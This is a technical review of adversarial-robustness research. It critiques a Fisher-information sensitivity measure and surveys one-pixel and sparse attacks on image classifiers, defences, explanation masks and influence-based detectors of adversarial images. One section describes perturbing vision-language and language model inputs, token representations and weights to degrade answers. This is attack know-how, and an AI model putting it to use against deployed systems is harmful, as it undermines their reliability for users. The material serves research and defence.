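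Shu and Zhu first calculated the FI of every training image, using its true label. For each network and dataset, they looked at the five images with the highest scores, and most of these 20 images were hard to recognise even for people. Scores were generally lower for DenseNet121, apart from several above 10 on CIFAR-10. By the formula, a score above 10 means the network gave the true label a probability below 9%, so it got these training images badly wrong.

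They then made artificial outliers by overlaying two MNIST digits of different classes, shifting them a little and choosing one of the two labels at random. They added 2,700 of these to the 54,000 ordinary training images, trained both networks for 50 more epochs, and tried to find the outliers. They compared FI with a version of the Jacobian norm that uses the gradient of the loss.

FI had clearly better precision than the other measure, meaning that a larger share of the images it flagged were outliers. The two looked almost equally good on a curve that plots the share of outliers found against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. But ordinary images outnumbered outliers by 20 to 1, so wrongly flagging only 5% of them would produce as many false alarms as there are outliers.

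The outliers probably have high FI because nothing in the image shows which of the two labels is the "right" one. Unless the network memorises the answer, it will give each label a probability of around one half, so the FI will be about 1. The loss gradient is a noisier indicator. With two classes, it equals $1-p$ times the sensitivity of the raw outputs to the pixels. FI leaves out this sensitivity, which varies between images for reasons that have little to do with the label.

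The experiment supports using FI to find outliers, but training loss would have produced the same ranking with a fraction of the computation. Shu and Zhu did not compare FI with loss or confidence, although Koh and Liang had made that comparison for self-influence.

### Comparing layers and networks

The second experiment perturbed the weights instead of the images. Shu and Zhu calculated FI for all of a network's weights together, then for each layer, again with one score per training image. The plots for the weights looked much like those for the images, with mostly lower scores for DenseNet121. They concluded that DenseNet121 is generally less sensitive to small changes in either the images or the weights.

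The ceiling is a simpler explanation. For a given image and label, perturbing all the pixels and perturbing all the weights both give $(1-p)/p$, so the two plots should agree almost perfectly, however sensitive the network really is to either kind of change.

The scores also followed a stable pattern from layer to layer, and Shu and Zhu saw no need to modify either architecture. But any layer with enough parameters to move the class probabilities in nine independent directions gets the maximum score. A layer in which a tiny weight change ruins the prediction can therefore score the same as one that tolerates large changes, so the experiment was very unlikely to identify a fragile layer.

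They next compared training and test images, this time using the predicted label. The table gives the FI values for CIFAR-10. The percentages in brackets are the confidence in the predicted label that the formula implies, and are not from the paper.

| Percentile of FI | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test | DenseNet121, training | DenseNet121, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.003 (99.7%) | 0.031 (97.0%) | 0.0001 (99.99%) | 0.002 (99.8%) |
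| 90th | 0.023 (97.8%) | 0.343 (74.5%) | 0.002 (99.8%) | 0.097 (91.2%) |
| 95th | 0.064 (94.0%) | 0.678 (59.6%) | 0.008 (99.2%) | 0.352 (74.0%) |
| 99th | 0.316 (76.0%) | 1.215 (45.1%) | 0.099 (91.0%) | 0.951 (51.3%) |
| Highest | 2.160 (31.6%) | 3.579 (21.8%) | 2.533 (28.3%) | 2.215 (31.1%) |

Shu and Zhu recommend choosing a network with low FI and similar values on training and test images, and they prefer DenseNet121 because it is also more accurate. In the table, both networks are less confident on test images than on training images, and DenseNet121 is more confident than ResNet50.

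That is a doubtful reason to prefer a network, because confidence can be misplaced. ResNet50 mislabelled about 1,130 of the 10,000 test images, but only about 200 test images had an FI of 1 or more, which corresponds to a confidence of 50% or less. The network was therefore more than 50% confident in over 80% of its mistakes. A network that was more confident in its mistakes would look better on this test.

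### Pixels and patches

In their last experiment, Shu and Zhu looked for vulnerable areas within an image. They perturbed the $k$ by $k$ square of pixels around each pixel, with $k$ equal to 1, 3, 5 or 7, and calculated the FI for the predicted label. They mapped the scores for the dog that DenseNet121 misclassified as a bird and the 1 that it misclassified as a 7. The vulnerable areas were mainly in or around the object and grew with $k$, while the edges of the image were less sensitive.

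A patch always scores at least as high as any pixel inside it, because a perturbation of the patch can leave all its other pixels unchanged. One high-scoring pixel is therefore enough to raise the scores of all 49 patches of 7 by 7 pixels that contain it. Larger patches also can't add much detail, because a 3-by-3 patch of a greyscale image already has nine values, which may be enough to reach the ceiling when there are ten classes. If the scores of larger patches still differ from place to place, one possible reason is that the computer's limited precision hides directions with very small effects.

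For a single greyscale pixel there is only one direction to move in, and the formula simplifies. If $a_k$ is the derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to that pixel's brightness and $c$ is the predicted class, then

$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{a_c^2}{\sum_k p_k a_k^2}.$$

Multiplying all the $a_k$ by 1,000 doesn't change the score, so a pixel with a barely measurable effect on the prediction can score as high as one with a huge effect. With two classes, any probability one class loses goes to the other, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient scores exactly $(1-p)/p$ and the map is flat.

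With more classes, the scores do differ between pixels, but they depend only on how the probability moves. Suppose an image has the probabilities 50.0% for "truck", 42.4% for "ship" and 7.6% for everything else. The score depends on where a pixel's effect goes:

| Effect of changing the pixel | FI for "truck" |
|---|---|
| Moves probability from "truck" to all other classes in proportion | 1.00 |
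| Moves probability from "truck" to "ship" only | 0.92 |
| Moves probability from "truck" to the other eight classes only, in proportion | 0.26 |
| Moves probability from "ship" to the other eight classes | 0 |

The first kind of pixel has the higher score, but someone who wants to flip the label would usually prefer the second, because "ship" is the nearest competing label.

Su and colleagues had already fooled networks by changing a single pixel. Shu and Zhu demonstrated a similar attack on two images that ResNet50 had labelled correctly, a CIFAR-10 truck and an MNIST digit 8, by altering the pixel with the highest FI in each. ResNet50 then classified the truck as a ship with 58.6% confidence and the 8 as a 3 with 69.66% confidence. Before the change, it gave the digit a 50.75% probability of being an 8 and a 49.15% probability of being a 3.

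Shu and Zhu say the two images have both a high probability for the correct label and a high FI. The ceiling on FI rules out this combination, and the images' probabilities, about 50%, are not high. The attacked pixels scored very close to the ceiling, with 0.988 out of a possible 1.0 for the truck and 0.968 out of 0.970 for the 8. For the 8, almost any pixel that affects the choice between "8" and "3" should score about the same, so a pixel having the highest score means very little.

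The two leading classes are so close that many other pixels might have worked as well. Shu and Zhu do not report trying a random pixel or the pixel with the largest gradient. Without such a comparison, their two hand-picked images show that a one-pixel attack is possible, but not that FI is a good way to find the pixel.

For a single pixel, $G$ is one number, the denominator of the formula above. It measures how far the class probabilities move per unit of brightness, which is the information FI leaves out. Zhu and colleagues interpret the corresponding entries of their matrix as the amount of perturbation that each component introduces. The squared gradient of $f$ is FI multiplied by $G$, so an ordinary saliency map already combines the size of a pixel's effect with the part that FI keeps. An attacker who can change brightness only slightly needs both. FI alone could still help separate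 pixels that affect the predicted class from those that only shift probability among the other classes.

### Using the measure in an attack

*mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) builds a complete attack around the measure, for an attacker with full access to the network. The attacker uses FI to select images that look vulnerable, then to select the pixels to change in each image. Particle swarm optimization works out the changes. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best version found by any candidate. Because this search needs no gradients, the attacker can choose how many pixels to change, which wrong label to aim for and how confident the network should be in that label.

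They tested the attack on ResNet32 networks and let each pixel change by at most 15% of the brightness range. They grouped the correctly classified images by their FI for the true label and compared the attack with five others, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps of this kind. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 test images. Its second column, which is not from the paper, converts the FI threshold into confidence.

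| FI of the images | Implied confidence | Number of images | mFI-PSO | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | up to 83% | 229 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 or more | up to 91% | 385 | 94.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.01 or more | up to 99% | 1,008 | 92.7% | 68.4% | 64.2% |

Success rates rise at higher thresholds for FGSM and PGD, which do not use FI, as well as for the FI-based attack. Shu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that FI helps their attack, but it would be expected anyway, because images are easier to attack when the network's confidence is lower. Selecting the same images by confidence would have been simpler.

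The new attack has a large lead in the last row. But PGD's 68% is surprisingly low for an undefended network and a limit as generous as 15%, and Shu and colleagues ran the competing attacks with a software library's default settings. They also did not test their own attack on randomly chosen pixels, so the swarm search may account for most of the attack's success.

Shu and colleagues also trained the networks further on adversarial images from each attack, to make them more robust. After training on images from mFI-PSO, the number of correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images with an FI of at least 0.01 fell from 1,008 to 441, the best result of the six attacks. They count this as a better defence. By the FI formula, it means that the network's confidence had risen above 99% on most of the images where it had been lower. The attack still succeeded on 98.9% of the remaining 441 images.

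Another of their tests is more convincing because it used only images with an FI of at least 0.01 in the original network. Among the images that each retrained network labelled correctly, mFI-PSO succeeded 45.5% of the time against the network trained on mFI-PSO's adversarial images, compared with 61% to 65% against the other five. This is a real gain in robustness, but the test used the same kind of attack that the network had trained on.

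### Language and vision-language models

Zhu later helped apply the measure to much larger models. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated FI for images given to Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and for the token representations and weights of several language models. They treated each multiple-choice question as a classification problem with four classes, one for each answer.

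Dai and colleagues' main example is a question about a marine food chain. The model gave the correct answer, "bat star", a probability of 0.72, and "kelp" 0.28. They report FI values between 0 and 1 for background pixels and up to 4.9 around the kelp and starfish. After they masked the ten patches with the highest scores, the model switched to "kelp" with a probability of 0.57.

The reported scores do not fit the measure's definition. With $p=0.72$ the measure cannot exceed 0.39, and even if the four answers were equally likely, it could not exceed 3. The scores should also be almost the same across the map, because the perturbation covers a pixel's three colour values, and three values are normally enough to move four probabilities in every direction. The scores that Dai and colleagues computed must therefore differ from what the formula in their paper gives, perhaps because of how they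 normalized the probabilities or because of numerical error.

Whatever they computed, it found parts of the image that affected accuracy. On a benchmark of questions about images, they masked the ten patches ranked highest by FI, by the Jacobian norm or by a saliency map. Masking by FI lowered accuracy the most in four of five categories. On questions about recognising actions, for instance, accuracy fell from 81% to 32% with FI, compared with 66% with the Jacobian norm and 78% with the saliency map. On questions about comparing attributes, masking by the Jacobian norm lowered accuracy slightly more than masking by FI.

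The differences were much smaller for text. Dai and colleagues attacked the 0.1% of dimensions with the highest scores in the representation of a prompt's first token. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, attacks guided by FI and by the Jacobian norm resulted in accuracies within about 2 percentage points of each other.

For weights, Dai and colleagues compared FI only with random choice. In one test on geography questions, setting the 1% of weights with the highest FI to zero pushed a model's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, while removing a random 5% made little difference. This is surprising because FI should ignore the size of each weight's effect, so it is again unclear what the computed scores contain. They also used FI to protect important weights when merging two models, which changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.4 percentage points, depending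 on the merging method.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues mention the ceiling or compare FI with the model's confidence. For whole images, that comparison would take one run of the network per image, and the formula predicts a perfect match. For pixels and weights, where FI could in principle add information beyond the model's confidence, a more useful test would compare the score as defined, the plain gradient and the product of the two.

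## Finding the few pixels that decide a prediction

Shu and Zhu's pixel maps rely on derivatives, which describe only the effect of very small changes. Perturbation tests instead change a pixel or a patch completely and run the network again. To explain a prediction, researchers delete parts of an image until the network stops recognising the object. To attack a network, they look for a few pixels that change the label while a person still sees the same object. In both cases they are looking for a small part of the image with a large effect, but the parts they find often differ.

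### Covering parts of an image

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in 2014. They covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the label "dog" unchanged, so neither dog looks important.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best region to cover instead of trying fixed patches. Their mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. If $\Phi(x;m)$ is the altered image and $f_c$ is the probability of the class, they minimize

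$$\lambda\sum_u (1-m_u) + f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The first term penalizes deleting pixels and the second is the probability that remains after deletion, so the result is a small region whose deletion destroys the prediction. The paper also describes the reverse problem of keeping the smallest region that preserves the prediction. In the photograph of two dogs, the deletion mask would have to cover both dogs, but the preservation mask could keep just one.

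A deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, and Fong and Vedaldi tried three fillers: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. The constant colour and the noise can create sharp edges that the network reacts to. In one example with a constant filler, the mask left the pole in the photograph untouched and added sharp shapes to the sky, yet the network no longer recognised the image correctly, which makes the mask closer to an adversarial example than to an explanation. Blur causes less of this problem, so they used it for most of their results. But blur removes detail and keeps the overall colour, so it probably understates how much a network relies on colour.

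To discourage such artefacts further, they enlarged the mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, penalized differences between neighbouring values and averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image:

$$\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m_u\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau;m))\right].$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many explanation methods into a common framework, describes these additions as key to producing visually compelling masks. The masks therefore look tidy partly because of the constraints, and a mask this smooth could not single out one pixel even if the prediction depended on that pixel.

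The masks led to discoveries that could be checked. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the spoon and the jar separately by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another explanation method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

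They also drew boxes around the regions that different methods highlighted, and measured the smallest box for each method that suppressed the class when blurred. Their own boxes were the smallest on average. This comparison favours masks trained with blur, but in a separate test on 5,000 images, simplified versions of the masks also suppressed the class with the other two fillers.

There is no obvious way to choose the constant $\lambda$, and changing it changes the size of the mask. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this choice by fixing the mask's area first. It finds the mask of that area that gives the highest output, then looks for the smallest area at which the best mask's output reaches a chosen level.

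### An example with three pixels

A small linear model shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the network computes

$$s=5a+2b-3c.$$

It answers "fish" if $s$ is positive and "dog" if $s$ is negative. For an image with $a=0.1$, $b=0.9$ and $c=0.1$, the score is 2, so the answer is "fish". The table gives the score after changing one pixel and leaving the other two alone:

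| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Score if black | Score if mid-grey | Score if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.1 | +5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | +2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | −3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

Pixel $a$ has the largest gradient, so it is the brightest point on a saliency map. But it is already almost black, so darkening it fully lowers the score by only 0.5. If deletion means painting a pixel black, $b$ matters most, because deleting it lowers the score by 1.8. Neither pixel can flip the label at any brightness, and only $c$ can, when it is turned white.

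The filler also changes the result. With grey instead of black, deleting $b$ lowers the score less than deleting $c$ does. Deleting $a$ changes the score the most, and it raises the network's confidence in "fish".

Fong and Vedaldi use a linear model to criticise gradient maps. Its gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show what the model used in a particular one. Setting a pixel to black changes the output by the pixel's weight times its brightness, which does depend on the image. An attacker, however, needs to know how far each pixel can still move and in which direction.

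### Choosing pixels by their derivatives

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack takes direction into account. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start with a wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants and calculate the derivative of every class output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel. For an attacker who brightens pixels, the score of pixel $i$ is

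$$S_i=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

provided that brightening the pixel raises the target's output and doesn't raise the total of the others. Otherwise $S_i$ is zero. In the three-pixel example with "dog" as the target, only $c$ passes this test. An attacker who could only darken pixels would start with $a$, which has the largest gradient, and would then need $b$ as well.

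Few single pixels in a real image meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues choose pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, so it narrowly fails. A second pixel, with derivatives of −0.5 and −6, also fails. Their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recalculates all the derivatives and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

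Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on LeNet with 30,000 MNIST digits, trying to make the network classify each one as each of the other nine digits. When they could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels worked only 64.7% of the time. They think this is because removing pixels leaves the network less information, but there are also far fewer pixels to darken, since most of an MNIST image is already black.

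The changes were visible, though people could usually still read the digits. In an online study, participants classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels were changed. The attack requires full access to the network, and these results come from one small network.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel, with no limit on its new colour. Their attack uses no derivatives and needs only the network's class probabilities.

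The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random guesses and runs for up to 100 rounds. Each round produces 400 new guesses, typically by adding half the difference between two existing guesses to a third. A new guess replaces its predecessor only if it does better, for instance by giving the target class a higher probability.

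Su and colleagues attacked three types of network on two versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often they could change the label to any wrong one:

| Network | Kaggle version, evolution | Kaggle version, random search | Original version, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

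The original version is a better guide than the Kaggle version, whose images have added noise, rotation and blur. Su and colleagues also attacked only correctly classified images in the original version, while their Kaggle tests included images that the networks already got wrong. Making a network give a wrong label chosen in advance was much harder on the original images, with success rates between 3.6% and 6%. Su and colleagues also changed the label that AlexNet, an older network, gave to 16.04% of 150 ImageNet photographs.

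The random search tried 100 random pixels and colours per image. On the Kaggle version, it worked more than 40% of the time against two of the networks. Shu and Zhu's one-pixel experiment therefore needed a comparison with random pixels, which it lacked.

The single-pixel attacks made a large change to a small part of the image. On CIFAR-10, they moved each colour channel by an average of 123 to 145 brightness steps out of 255. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) spread the change over five pixels and reduced the average to 19.39 steps per channel, which is much harder to see.

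*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) found that pixels near a vulnerable one tend to be vulnerable too. The weak point is therefore more like a small area than a single pixel, which makes sense because the network's filters combine neighbouring pixels.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method. They describe the research as methodologically uneven and too reliant on toy datasets. They list the vulnerability of transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, as a subject for future work.

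### Stronger attacks on a few pixels

In most recent work, the attacker may change up to $k$ pixels instead of just one. Each can be changed to any colour, and researchers report the network's robust accuracy. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines three attacks. Two are versions of sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), which uses gradients to choose both the pixels and their colours. The third, Sparse-RS, randomly swaps pixels in and out of the set it changes and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake.

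*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) investigates why neither approach is enough alone. It measures the network's margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$ and $v$ is the change to that pixel's $C$ colour values, then the true change in the margin, $\Delta m$, satisfies

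$$\left|\Delta m-g_i^\top v\right|\le \tfrac12\lambda_i C,$$

where $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. For the tiny changes in an ordinary attack, the error would almost vanish. Here a pixel may go from black to white, so the error can be larger than the predicted effect.

In practice, the predicted effect of changing a pixel was often wrong. Partway through an attack, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels by predicted effect were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The gradient changed fastest at the pixels where it was largest.

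The sign of the gradient was more useful than its size. Setting each of a pixel's three colour values to its minimum or maximum gives eight possible colours. Choosing among them by the gradient's signs found the best one in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), therefore uses gradients only to suggest which pixels to swap and what colour to give them. It then runs the network and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack's loss. When the attack kept every suggestion without this check, the network still labelled 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly.

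A calculation in the paper shows why checking helps so much. Suppose an attack can change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and needs at least 10 of those to be among the 50 that would help it. Choosing 20 pixels at random would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 tries.

GRS beat the combined test, sparse-AutoAttack, or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half the computation that sparse-AutoAttack can require. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends attacks of this kind by limiting the number of individual colour values, whole pixels or groups of pixels that change.

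### Defending against changes to a few pixels

The leading defences are sAT and sTRADES, according to *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). Both train a network on adversarial images made with sPGD, which is slow because each image requires many attack steps. Using a single step is faster, but the network can suddenly lose its robustness during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The paper's method reduces this problem by softening the labels and using a loss that balances accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images.

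However, a network that resists the attack used in training can still be vulnerable to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that networks trained with sAT and sTRADES labelled 75% to 84% of images correctly under sPGD, the attack used in training, but only 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS. On these networks the gradient ranked pixels in roughly the wrong order, so part of their apparent robustness came from gradients that misdirected sPGD.

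A defence can detect attacks instead of making the network resist them. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector that recognised sPGD attacks on 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels almost every time. Changing one pixel leaves less to detect than changing ten, so these results don't show whether the detector would catch a one-pixel attack.

### Whether explanations mark the attacked pixels

If an explanation shows which pixels a prediction depends on, it should mark the pixels changed in a successful attack. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this idea to test three explanation methods. It confines attacks to known parts of an image and measures how much those parts overlap with the features that each method selects. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. LIME usually treats a group of similar neighbouring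 pixels as one feature, so it can't match a one-pixel attack exactly.

The type of attack also affects the overlap. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) found that changing a few pixels draws the saliency map towards them, while projected gradient descent, which changes the whole image slightly, spreads the saliency out.

Fong and Vedaldi computed deletion masks for images attacked with such slight changes all over. The masks looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on them could tell attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying each mask to its attacked image restored the network's original label 41% of the time. Removing an attack's effect from a limited region is therefore sometimes enough to undo it, even when the attack covers the whole image.

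All of these maps are made after the attack, when the changed pixels already affect the prediction. An attacker needs to know beforehand which pixels to change, and gradients are much worse at identifying those. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the two tasks on four robust ImageNet networks. Gradients were fairly good at ranking the contributions of pixels the attack had already changed. The Spearman correlations with the true effect of undoing each change were 0.63 to 0.65. For pixels the attack had not yet changed, the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.12. The first ranking has the advantage of using the actual size of each change, which an ordinary saliency map does not include. This ranking was also less reliable on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was at most 0.25 for seven of the 12 networks.

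A clear saliency map does not guarantee safety either. Adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse maps, in which a few pixels are strong and the rest are near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the training objective. An attacker who can shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against this attacker penalizes that sum, and such penalties tend to push many entries to zero. But a network with a sparse gradient can still be vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. In the linear model with 10,000 pixels, concentrating the same total weight in 100 of them allowed a single pixel to flip the label.

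### Flip points

Masks limit the area that changes, and sparse attacks limit the number of pixels. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, limit the overall distance instead. A flip point is an input at which the network is undecided between two classes. For an input $x$ and a network with two classes, the closest flip point $\hat x$ solves

$$\min_{\hat x}\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_1(\hat x)=\tfrac12,$$

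where $z_1$ is the probability of the first class. With more classes, the two in question must have equal probabilities that exceed all the others. The distance to $\hat x$ measures how fragile the prediction is, and the difference $\hat x-x$ shows which features would have to change.

In the three-pixel example, the closest flip point within the allowed brightness range is about $a=0$, $b=0.67$ and $c=0.45$, at a distance of 0.43. All three pixels change, each by less than the 0.67 that $c$ would need to change to flip the label by itself. The closest flip point gives the smallest combination of changes that flips the label, which may not include any pixel that could flip it alone.

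Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks on MNIST, each on half of the training images, using 100 numbers to summarize each image. The networks made more than 73% of their mistakes with at least 80% confidence, so confidence was a poor indicator of error. The distance to the closest flip point was a much better indicator, because it was almost always small for mistakes. One network labelled an 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence, but the image was only 0.16 from the boundary with "8". The next closest boundary, with "5", was 0.56 away. Shu and Zhu's measure depends only on confidence, so it would be about 0.02 for this image, near the bottom of its range.

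The distance to a flip point can also be used to choose training examples. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary selected the 9,463 training images within 0.75 of a flip point and trained a new network on those alone. It reached 97.9% accuracy on the test set, compared with 96.2% for the same number of random images and 90.6% for the images farthest from their flip points. Images near a boundary therefore had more influence on its location. The experiment measured only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the finding that leaving out hard images can improve robustness.

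On a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, the average distance in the test set was 0.022 for mistakes and 0.103 for correct answers, although the network was at least 97.4% confident in every mistake. The test set was a fifth of the data and accuracy was 94.7%, so the comparison is based on about six mistakes.

The search for a flip point can stop at one that is not the closest. The true distance is then shorter than the reported one, so a prediction may be more fragile than it appears but never less. The result also depends on how the features are scaled, a problem that Shu and Zhu's measure was designed to avoid. Scaling matters most when the features have different units. For one person in a census dataset, the closest flip point between high and low income changed race, type of employer and marital status but reduced working hours only from 60 to 59.8 a week. The change of race suggests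 that the network may be biased. But whether a different race counts as a smaller change than working ten fewer hours depends on how many hours the researcher treats as equivalent to a different race. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend consulting subject experts when setting that scale.

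## Detecting adversarial images by their influential training examples

A network can give an adversarial image the wrong label with high confidence, so its output alone doesn't reveal the attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) compare the image with the training examples that most help the network's prediction, as measured by influence scores. They hypothesize that for a normal photograph of a dog, the network represents these examples in nearly the same way as the photograph. If someone alters the photograph so that the network calls it a cat, the examples that most support "cat" should be much further from it in the network's representation.

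### How the detector works

Distance here means distance in the network's embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer before the class outputs. To check a new image, the detector goes through four steps:

1. It takes the label that the network predicts and calculates every training example's influence on the loss for that label.
2. It keeps the $M$ most helpful examples, which have the most negative scores, and the $M$ most harmful ones.
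3. It sorts the whole training set by distance from the new image in the embedding, then records the rank and distance of each of the $2M$ examples.
4. It passes these $4M$ numbers to a logistic regression, which estimates whether the image is adversarial.

The most helpful examples might have ranks such as 3, 8 and 20 for a normal image, but ranks in the thousands for an adversarial one. The detector can also repeat the third step for other layers, which adds $4M$ numbers per layer.

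Cohen and colleagues train the logistic regression on normal images and adversarial versions of them, without changing the network.

### Results on six attacks

Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used 49,000 training images from each dataset, 1,000 to train the detector and 10,000 to test it, leaving out any that the network already misclassified. They chose $M$ separately for each attack and dataset, with values from 30 to 500.

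The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), DeepFool, CW and EAD. DeepFool moves an image just across the nearest class boundary, CW searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and EAD is a variant of CW that favours changing fewer pixels.

They compared the detector with three others that also use the network's internal layers. The deep nearest-neighbour method checks whether an image's neighbours share its predicted label. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the image is from the average of the nearest class, adjusted for the spread of that class.

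The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A detector that guessed would have an AUC of 50%.

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 87.8 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 83.5 |
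| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 93.7 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 93.8 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, LID | 92.3 | 78.6 | 51.6 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-100, influence | 100.0 | 97.5 | 77.2 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 74.9 |

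On SVHN, the influence detector scored at least 96% against every attack. Across all three datasets, it had the best or tied-best score in 15 of 18 cases.

These scores apply only when the defender trains the detector on the same attack it later faces. When Cohen and colleagues trained it only on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, its AUC fell to 80% for DeepFool, 84% for CW and 70% for EAD. A version that used only the embedding scored 98%, 99% and 87%. The other layers therefore seem to contain patterns that help detect only FGSM.

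### What the influence scores contribute

Influence scores are often poor estimates of retraining in deep networks, but the detector can still work if the selected examples differ consistently between normal and adversarial images. It is less clear that the detector works for the reason Cohen and colleagues give. They tested each kind of number separately on CIFAR-10, using only the embedding:

| Numbers used | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
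|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.9 | 85.3 | 98.3 | 81.9 |
| Distances of helpful examples | 84.2 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.4 | 51.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Distances of harmful examples | 79.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 90.0 |
| All four | 87.8 | 97.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

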